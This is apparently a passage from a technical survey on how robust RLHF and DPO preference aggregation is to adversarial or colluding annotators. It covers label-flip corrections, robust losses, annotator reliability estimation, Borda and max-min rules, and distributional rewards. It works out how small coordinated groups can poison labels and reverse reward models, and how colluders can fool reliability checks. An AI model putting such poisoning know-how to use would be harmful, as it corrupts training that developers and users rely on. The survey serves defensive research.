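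Unlike a majority vote on each comparison, this works even when every comparison has only one label. An annotator who supplies ten times as many labels as the others still gets one vote per feature. But the reversal threshold, Δ/(1 + Δ), is the same. If 60% of honest annotators want shorter answers and the rest want longer ones, bad annotators can reverse the result once they make up more than 17% of the total.

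The formal guarantee limits an annotator's gain from misreporting to an amount proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, and to a factor for how well that annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies. Halving the limit takes four times as many labels from each annotator. With honest reports, the shortfall from the best average welfare is of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a coverage factor. Doubling the number of annotators reduces the first term but doubles the second, unless each annotator supplies four times as many labels. The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as annotators are added. It doesn't in a skewed population. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median is 1 but the mean is −0.2, so the method maximises a feature that lowers average welfare.

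The guarantee covers only one annotator misreporting alone, and two can gain by trading votes. Suppose five annotators judge a policy's humour and formality, each of which can range from −1 to 1. Annotator 1 gives humour a weight of 2 and formality −1, and annotator 2 has the opposite weights. For each feature, one of the other three annotators likes it and two dislike it. If everyone reports honestly, both features lose by three to two. If annotators 1 and 2 each pretend to like the other's favourite, both features win by three to two, and each of the pair goes from a return of −1 to 1.

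Strategyproofness also does not protect against people who sincerely want a harmful result, since they need not misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results for linear rewards and report no experiments.

### Two bad raters out of five

If at most two of five raters are bad, the median of the five scores stays within the range of the honest scores, but two bad raters can push it to either end of that range. Suppose three honest raters give a response 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two bad raters both give it 0.9. The median of all five is 0.3, while the median of the honest three is 0.2. The median cannot exceed the highest honest score because it is the third-highest of the five, and at most two scores can be above that honest score. By the same argument, it cannot fall below the lowest honest score.

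Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) make a stronger claim in *No-Harm-Jury*. Five language models score answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and an answer counts as "Critical" if the median for any kind is at least 0.4. According to the paper, if up to two jurors are adversarial, the result equals the median of the other three, so the adversaries cannot corrupt the verdict. The example above contradicts this. The median ignores how extreme the outer scores are, but two adversarial scores on the same side still shift which honest score is in the middle.

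In one of the paper's cases, two of the five jurors could have changed the verdict. The jurors scored the informational harm of an answer about typhoid fever at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The median was 0.6, and no other kind of harm reached 0.4. If the juror who gave 0.7 and one of those who gave 0.6 had reported 0 instead, the median would have been 0.3 and the answer would have passed. The other three jurors' scores alone have a median of 0.5, which is still Critical.

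### Correcting for a known flip rate

Several proposals change the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of a response y, where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. The loss is otherwise the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so most of these changes also work for reward models.

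Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips a known share ε of the labels. Write L(A ≻ B) for the ordinary loss on a label that prefers A to B. For a label that reads A ≻ B, their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(A ≻ B) − ε L(B ≻ A)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct label is A ≻ B, and the training label is A ≻ B with probability 1 − ε and B ≻ A with probability ε. If we average the two corrected losses, weighted by these probabilities, the terms in L(B ≻ A) cancel and L(A ≻ B) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1. On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

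The formula divides by zero at ε = 1/2, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the data needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². This is about 1.6 times the amount needed with clean labels when 10% are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

When a single pair has many labels and a share c of them favours A, the correction changes the fitted margin from the log-odds of c to the log-odds of (c − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This moves the share away from one half but never across it, so the winner stays the same. The table shows the margins for a pair on which 60% of honest annotators prefer A, so the clean margin is 0.41. Conservative DPO, an older method, mixes the two losses with weights 1 − ε and ε, which pulls the margin towards zero.

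| Bad labels | Ordinary | Conservative | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 20% of annotators always choose B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The correction exactly recovers the clean margin when the flips are random. When the bad annotators all favour B, the wrong option already wins, and the correction increases its lead.

The experiments used random label flips. In one, a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, and a sentiment classifier scored its reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for corrected DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss scored 0.94 and the ordinary one 0.78.

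The true flip rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε, the assumed flip rate, and chose 10% because it gave the best accuracy on test labels. With Llama 2 7B, corrected DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. But choosing ε this way cannot reveal a bias that the test labels share with the training labels.

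### Treating bad labels as outliers

R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, doesn't need a flip rate. It gives every label its own offset δ, so that the probability of the observed label is σ(m + δ), where m is the margin in favour of the chosen response. Training fits the reward and all the offsets together, with a penalty of λ|δ| for each label. This is an L1 penalty, which keeps most offsets at exactly zero. For a fixed reward, the best offset is

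δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

A label that agrees well enough with the model has no offset and counts as usual. For any other label, the offset raises m + δ to log(1/λ − 1), where the label's influence on the reward is λ. R3M therefore caps the influence of a suspect label without removing the label.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes a redescending loss called Hölder-DPO. The paper proves that under ordinary, conservative and corrected DPO, a flipped label keeps some influence however strongly the model contradicts it. Hölder-DPO multiplies the pull by σ(m)^γ, a power of the probability the model gives the label, so the influence of a very implausible label falls to zero. The table compares the pulls for ε = 0.2, λ = 0.2 and γ = 1. The change down each column matters more than the absolute size.

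| Margin for the observed label | Ordinary | Corrected | R3M | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (model agrees) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| −5 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

R3M behaves like a median, because a label's pull stays constant however implausible the label is. Hölder-DPO behaves like the kernel mode and ignores labels far from the model's prediction. It is the closest thing to a mode estimator for A/B labels.

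Like the kernel mode, it is also weak against bad values that are close to the good ones. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. But on a pair where honest annotators split 60–40, an accurate model would give a false label for B a probability of 40%. With γ = 1, that label's pull is 0.24, the same as that of an honest label for A. If colluders supply enough labels to shift the model towards their own preference, the model will give low probabilities to the honest labels instead.

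*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a similar limit. It gives each comparison a reliability weight w, which is 1 if the label matches the true preference, 0 if it is the opposite, and 1/2 if it is uninformative. With a free weight for every comparison, the method could fit any set of labels, so it has to assume that most comparisons are reliable.

R3M's theoretical guarantee limits the harm from rare bad labels, but it doesn't show that R3M reduces that harm. It bounds the squared error in the reward by a constant times s/n plus the error expected with clean data, where s is the number of bad labels among n. The bound shrinks to zero only if the share of bad labels does too, so if 5% of labels are always bad, it stays above zero however much data is collected. The theorem also sets the penalty weight λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over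 n labels. Raising an offset then adds more to the penalty than to the average log-likelihood, whatever the margin, so every fitted offset is zero and R3M is identical to ordinary training.

The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on synthetic preferences. In the harshest test, they reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons in each batch. The table gives the final return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The percentages follow from the paper's formula and its figure of 6.25% for the mildest case.

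| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah: ordinary / R3M | Ant: ordinary / R3M | Hopper: ordinary / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M does better in eight of the nine cases, though often by less than the variation between runs. At 25%, both methods fail. Their failure suggests that reversing clear preferences does serious damage, as the linear calculation predicts. Wu, however, found that a language reward model withstood such reversals well.

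R3M's gains were sometimes larger with milder errors. When simulated annotators made many mistakes on close comparisons, the return on the Hopper task rose from 0.36 to 0.65. Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to Llama 2 7B with unaltered human labels. The trained model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. A simpler method discarded pairs with small learned reward differences and trained again. It did as well on summaries (62.6%) but required twice as much training.

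Yang and colleagues give guarantees against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, up to a fixed number. They trim comparisons from the DPO loss and bound the total error by the error trimming causes on clean data plus the error from the flips that remain. In their experiments, trimming worked well against flips chosen for the largest impact, and regularisation helped limit the damage from another targeted attack. The guarantees hold for log-linear models, and they leave neural networks mostly to future work.

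### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates the correct labels together with each annotator's error rates. For A/B labels, it estimates how often each annotator chooses A when A is better and how often they choose B when B is better. These separate rates can capture habits such as favouring the first response shown. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference learning. It alternates between estimating the annotators' reliability and estimating the true preferences, then gives more reliable labels greater weight in training.

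Here is one round of the estimation, simplified so that each annotator has a single accuracy. Five annotators label the same ten comparisons.

1. Start with the majority labels. Annotators 1 and 2 match them on nine comparisons, which gives them an estimated accuracy of 90%. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 each match six, which gives them 60%.
2. Recalculate the labels using these accuracies. On the comparison that annotators 1 and 2 lost, they chose A and the others chose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds for A are now (0.9/0.1)² × (0.4/0.6)³ = 81 × 8/27 = 24. The estimate switches to A, with a probability of 96%.
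3. Re-estimate the accuracies from the new probabilities. Suppose that on three of the other nine comparisons, one of annotators 3 to 5 agreed with annotators 1 and 2, and on the other six, two of them did. Annotators 1 and 2 rise to 99%, and the other three fall to about 50%, no better than guessing.

Annotators 1 and 2 now decide every comparison. If they are experts, this improves on the majority vote. But the calculation would be the same if they shared a bias, because the only evidence of their accuracy is that they always agree with each other and often with someone else. Perfect agreement is strong evidence of skill only under the model's assumption that annotators err independently.

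The next example shows when a coordinated group gets itself rated reliable. Five annotators label many comparisons. Three are honest and make independent errors. The other two always choose the longer response, which is better in half of the comparisons. The last two columns show how often the colluders win when the shorter response is better.

| Accuracy of honest annotators | First rating: colluders | First rating: honest | Colluders win by majority vote | Colluders win after repeated estimation |
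|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 69% | 66% | 100% |
| 80% | 74% | 76% | 49% | 100% |
| 90% | 64% | 87% | 27% | 3% |

When honest annotators are right 90% of the time, they agree often enough to reveal the colluders, whose estimated accuracy falls to about 50%. The result is far better than a majority vote. When honest annotators are right only 70% of the time, the colluders are rated as more accurate from the start, because each colluder always has one other panel member who is certain to agree. At 80%, the colluders start slightly behind but overtake the honest annotators after a few rounds. Estimating reliability therefore helps most when honest annotators largely agree, and can be worse than a simple vote when they don't.

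Some models allow for annotators who are consistently wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of Bradley-Terry in which annotator k prefers i to j with probability σ(αₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where s is an option's score. A positive α means the annotator is reliable, zero means they are guessing, and a negative value means they reverse their labels, which become useful evidence once the model flips them back. But reversing the sign of every α and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show which group of annotators is reversing them. Identifying that group requires an outside assumption, such as that most annotators are honest.

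Rating annotators by their self-consistency does not help against colluders either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests multiplying each annotator's part of the reward model's loss by a reliability score based on self-consistency, but someone who always chooses the longer answer would get a high score.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates how much estimating each annotator's reliability can help against individual bad annotators. The pool had five experts, five mediocre annotators and two adversarial ones who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, the majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct labels, a vote weighted by estimated reliability 88.1%, and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's lead over the majority vote shrank to between 3.0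 and 3.5 points. The simulation did not train reward models on the resulting labels.

### Direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared aggregation by mode, median and mean by training reward models on the same preference data with coordinated bad annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists aggregation rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging as one possible defence, along with models of how annotators differ and richer kinds of feedback.

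Hao and Duan (2026) make the nearest comparison in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. They study workers who report how likely one response is to be right, for example about whether a road is congested, and who may misreport to gain influence. The platform combines the reports to train a language model with DPO. The platform later learns the true answer, from road sensors in the traffic example, and adjusts each worker's weight.

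Hao and Duan prove that the median and Dawid-Skene-style weighting can both fall short of the most accurate worker by an amount that does not shrink over time. The median can do so even when everyone is honest, because it never gives that worker full control. Under Hao and Duan's own weighting rule, each worker does best by reporting honestly, and the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The rule also outperformed the methods they compared it with in their fine-tuning experiments.

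These results don't settle the choice for ordinary preference data. Hao and Duan's workers act selfishly rather than as a coordinated group, and their comparison does not include a mode. Their rule also depends on learning the correct answer afterwards, for example from a road sensor, so workers cannot earn a high rating just by agreeing with each other. No such check is available when annotators judge which of two short stories is better.

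Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of mode against mean for reward models. They compared majority labels with individual votes but included no planted attackers.

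## Where does a mode fail when honest preferences are divided?

Majority votes, reliability estimates and robust losses work best when honest annotators largely agree, because bad labels then stand out. But honest annotators often disagree because they want different things. When they do, a few bad annotators can change the mode, and even without bad annotators, the mode gives the minority's preferences no weight.

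### Thresholds for divided groups

Suppose annotators choose among three answers, and 40% of the honest ones pick the first, 35% the second and 25% the third. The honest margin between the first two is 0.05, so the reversal threshold, Δ/(1 + Δ), is 4.8%. With 1,000 honest annotators, 51 bad ones who back the second answer are enough to make it the mode. The threshold is 13% for the third answer and 29% for an answer that no honest annotator chose.

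A newcomer needs less support when honest opinion is more varied. If honest annotators divide equally among k answers, each answer has a share (1 − ε)/k of all labels. A new answer that only bad annotators choose has a share ε, and it draws level when

ε = 1/(k + 1).

When honest annotators split into equal groups, adversaries who back a different answer need 33% of all votes to tie with two groups, 25% with three and 10% with nine. If they back an answer that one of the groups already prefers, they need just one vote to make it win.

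Removing contested comparisons, as NVIDIA did, avoids these thin margins but leaves the reward model with no data on the questions that divide people.

### Two camps on a rating scale

Suppose 52% of honest annotators rate a response 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other 48% rate it 6. Suppose also that 4% of all annotators are adversarial.

| Statistic | Honest ratings only | 4% bad, all rating 6 | 4% bad, all rating 7 |
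|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.92 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Median | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Mode | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The mode jumps by four points if more than 3.8% of annotators are bad and they all give the same rating as the smaller camp. The median jumps at the same share, but the bad annotators need only give ratings above 2. It jumps instead of shifting gradually because no honest ratings lie between the camps. Although the mean is generally the least robust of the three statistics, it moves the least here, by at most 0.12. However, the mean of 3.92 is not close to any annotator's rating.

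Even when a response's score is stable, its ranking against another response may not be. Suppose every honest annotator rates a rival response 5, so the rival beats the divided response by either mean or mode. Just under 4% of annotators can reverse the order of the modes, while reversing the order of the means takes 15%, even if the adversarial annotators rate the divided response 7 and the rival 1. If the rival's honest rating is 4 instead, 1.3% can reverse the order of the means, and the mode is the safer choice.

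### Strength of preference

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit from output A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.6 from A and 2.0 from B, but the mode of their A/B labels is A. The mean of those labels also favors A, because they don't record how strong each preference is. Averaging labels that do record strength would favor B, but annotators could exaggerate. If bad annotators can claim a gain of 5 from A, they reverse the result once they make up 22% of the total, and if claims have no upper limit, a single bad annotator can reverse it.

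*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users a little but deprives poorer ones of advice on how to afford college.

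A/B labels can carry some information about the strength of preferences if people choose less consistently when they care less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who gains 1 from A picks it 73% of the time, and someone who gains 5 from B picks it 99% of the time. In the 60–40 example, A then gets 44% of the labels, so B wins. But the fitted margin in B's favour is only 0.24, while the true average is 1.4.

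*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed features, standard training weights annotators by how unpredictable their choices are, so uncertain people count for more than confident ones. If the differences between responses on a single feature follow a standard normal distribution, an annotator whose reward puts a weight of 5 on that feature counts about 36% as much as one with a weight of 1. If 70% of annotators have a weight of 1 and 30% have a weight of −5, the average is −0.8, but the fitted weight is positive. The same effect limits exaggeration, because an annotator's weight, however extreme, can influence the fit only 1.9 times as much as a weight of 1.

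### The Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove that, whatever the hidden context is, standard training with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted rewards ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative.

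Halpern and colleagues show that this happens because training matches each response's predicted chance to its actual chance, and the predicted chance always rises with the reward.

The Borda ranking can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each output beats the others.

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
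|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the most common first choice and beats each rival by 60 to 40, but standard training gives B the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If the developer first replaces the labels on each pair with a majority vote, training follows Copeland's method, and A comes first because it wins both its pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner, here B, as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, though critics say the rule favours bland responses.

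The labels don't determine which of the two outputs is better for people on average. Suppose the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, while the 60% value A at 3, B at 1 and C at 0. A then has the highest average value (1.8, against 1 for B). If the 60% instead value A at 1.2, B has the highest average (1, against 0.72 for A). Every annotator submits the same ranking in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

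How bad the loss can get depends on how consistently people choose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers values between 0 and 1, where an annotator prefers one output to another with probability σ(β × the difference in value). The best possible average value is then at most

[(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))]²

times the Borda winner's. For β = 5, this is 6.4. Halpern and colleagues report that no rule that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio much below β/2 when β is large.

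In this example, the Borda winner, B, is also easier to displace than the majority winner, A. Bad annotators who rank the outputs A, C, B put A ahead in the Borda count once they make up 9% of all annotators, but it takes 17% to make B beat A in a majority vote. Annotators who sincerely prefer A also have a reason to rank B last, and A wins the Borda count if more than a third of them do.

The winner also depends on which outputs are compared. Without C, A wins 60–40. If the comparisons include C and four nearly identical versions of A, each version of A scores 54% and B scores 52%. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it depends on how the developer defines closeness. Unless the developer applies such a correction, whoever selects the outputs can change the winner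 without adding a bad label.

### Why labels can't separate a minority from a conspiracy

Consider two situations with the same annotators and the same comparisons, each between a short answer and a long one.

- Everyone is honest. 70% prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones.
- All honest annotators prefer short answers, but they make up only 70% of the total. The other 30% have agreed to choose the long answer every time.

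Ideally, an aggregation rule would give the 30% some weight in the first situation and none in the second. No rule that uses only the labels can do this:

1. Each label in one situation has an identical counterpart in the other. The vote counts are the same, and so is each annotator's full record.
2. The rule therefore receives the same input in both situations. It must give the same output, or the same probabilities of each output if it involves chance.
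3. Suppose the rule gives the 30% weight with probability q. It wrongly ignores the honest minority with probability 1 − q and wrongly listens to the conspiracy with probability q.
4. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half.

If no coordinated 30% of annotators can influence an aggregation rule, then no honest 30% can either. This applies to a group of any size and to a mean, a mode or a neural network, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

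The guarantees for the robust estimators in earlier sections rule out divided honest preferences by assumption. They require honest values to have a single peak, or honest ballots to come from one true ranking, so any separate cluster must be contamination. That is reasonable for measurements of the speed of light, but on questions of taste or politics, a separate cluster can be an honest minority.

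*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) models A/B labelling in which some annotators have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. In this model, anonymous labels determine only the overall lean towards A or B. A 70–30 split, for example, fits all three populations below. In each of them, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time.

| Population | How often an annotator who labels the pair twice changes the answer |
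|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 70% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% have no preference | 30% |

Asking each annotator the same question twice separates these cases. If annotators disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier answers, the difference between the two rates measures lasting differences between annotators. Allowing "no preference" as an answer shows how many people have none.

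Both remedies need many more labels than usual. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per comparison in their simulations, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention. Neither remedy detects collusion, because colluders who always choose the long answer give the same answer twice, as do annotators with firm, honest preferences. Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting disagreement may reflect real differences in values or just different readings of the task.

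Other kinds of feedback have the same limit. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator can, under certain conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population. Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is. But colluders can imitate an existing type of annotator and choose how long they take to respond.

### What extra information could do

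To tell the two groups apart, a developer needs evidence that honest people can supply more easily than colluders can fake.

The easiest way to check annotators is to include questions with known answers. Suppose a developer mixes in 20 comparisons, with the longer answer clearly worse in half of them, and honest annotators get 90% right. Requiring at least 15 correct answers would remove about 98% of annotators who guess at random and about 1% of honest ones. It would also remove anyone who always picks the longer answer, because they would get exactly ten right.

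But these checks use up labels, and they work only on questions that have an agreed answer. Colluders who lie only about one disputed topic pass every check on other topics. Checks that the developer writes on the disputed topic itself test whether annotators share the developer's opinion.

Verifying identities can stop one person from running hundreds of accounts, but it reduces annotators' privacy and cannot show that 300 real people are sincere. Knowing who people are can also help a developer decide whose judgement matters most. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes earlier hate speech research arguing that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority among the annotators. Giving that group's ratings more weight would help, but it would also give attackers a reason to claim membership. Recorded traits are also only a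 rough guide, since people who match on all of them can still disagree sharply, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

A track record is useful when later events show who was right, as with Hao and Duan's road sensors. But it takes time to build, so newcomers don't have one, and a patient attacker can earn a good one before misusing it. On matters of taste, no later event settles the answer, so a track record can only measure agreement with other annotators, as reliability models do, and annotators with minority preferences score badly.

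Annotators could also explain their choices. If someone prefers B because A invents a legal case, a reviewer can check whether the case exists. But writing reasons takes much longer than clicking, and colluders can have an AI system write plausible ones. Honest people's reasons aren't fully reliable either. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, participants often defended a response they had rejected.

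### Rewards with a spread

A developer can keep the disagreement in the reward model instead of trying to decide which dissenters are genuine. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's labels, which would make this possible. It also reports that training on aggregated labels rewards a decisive choice just as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

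Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance. If response a has mean μₐ and standard deviation sₐ, the model predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. This suits two camps better, because a normal distribution fitted to the ratings of 2 and 6 above would peak near 4.

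They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The combined data don't indicate which standard applied. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its predicted values, so a response that some annotators strongly dislike gets a low score.

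| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

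The improvement came from being cautious where annotators disagreed, not from predicting a distribution alone. This caution lowered accuracy by about two points compared with the standard model. The mixture of standards was also detectable from the models' predictions. In the mean-and-variance version, the response itself explained 53% of the variation in value on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate parts.

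This kind of caution gives small groups something close to a veto. Suppose honest annotators value a response at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an adversarial 5% value it at −4. If the model learns the resulting mean and variance correctly, the mean falls by only 0.25, but the 1st percentile of the fitted normal distribution falls by 1.86. The same mechanism protects an honest 5% whom the response would harm.

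Fang and colleagues' variance-aware model, described earlier, detects divisive responses from its two coarse quality labels. For example, if the low threshold is 0 and the high one is 1, a response that 69% of judgements put above the low threshold and 31% above the high one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2, which indicates a more divisive response.

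Fang and colleagues report consistent gains over other reward models on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also report gains in the language models trained on the rewards. In these tests, other reward models or AI judges supplied the quality labels. This is cheap, but if those models learned from contaminated preferences, their bias enters the new model through labels that supposedly serve as a neutral reference point.

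### Mixtures of rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that prefer one response matches the share of annotators who do. The method works without knowing who gave which label. The paper proves that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε. In its experiments, such mixtures matched the annotators' shares better than any single reward function could.

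The developer can train one language model on each reward function and answer every request with a model drawn at random, weighted by its share of annotators. A coordinated 30% of annotators would then control about three answers in ten. Under a majority vote, the same group would control no answers if honest annotators all agreed, but would control every answer if honest annotators were split closely enough. A mixture therefore avoids sudden reversals, but it guarantees bad annotators influence in proportion to their numbers.

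The paper also shows how to remove reward functions that disagree too much with the population. In a 70–30 split where the two groups disagree on every comparison, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random annotator 30% of the time, and the minority's 70% of the time. One permitted rule removes any reward function that disagrees more than about twice as often as the best one. When the mixture matches the annotators' shares almost exactly, that limit is about 60%, so the rule removes the minority's reward function whether or not its supporters are sincere.

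### Serving the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use a mixture differently. They assign each annotator to the one of several reward models that best explains that person's labels, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then they train the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

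They first measured how a single reward model treats a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority two to one, the reward model already predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. Taking a majority vote before training would not help the minority, because the larger group would win wherever the two disagreed.

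On the same pair of groups, the max-min model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A single reward trained on data split ten to one between the groups scored 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the max-min method was apparently trained on equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about seven points, so the max-min model's advantage is uncertain.

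The max-min rule is very vulnerable to adversarial annotators who pass as a minority, because a group's size doesn't matter once it has its own reward model. Suppose 5% of annotators are adversarial and form one of three groups. One policy gives the two honest groups 0.8 and 0.7 and the adversarial group 0.1, while another gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The rule chooses the second policy because its lowest score is higher, which roughly halves the benefit to the honest groups. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method isn't strategyproof. Limiting the number of groups helps somewhat, since a small adversarial faction may be merged into a larger group, but a small honest minority would lose its separate group in the same way.

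Experiments in a related field, distributionally robust optimisation, have met this problem. The method trains a model to do well on the data it currently handles worst, and *DORO* (2021) points out that this data also contains more outliers. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the method gave poor and unstable results until the researchers removed the outliers, and the results worsened again when they added new ones, such as flipped labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) develops algorithms for training data of which an adversary has corrupted a fixed share. These algorithms must rely on assumptions about what uncorrupted data look like, and a small honest minority can violate those assumptions just as adversaries do.
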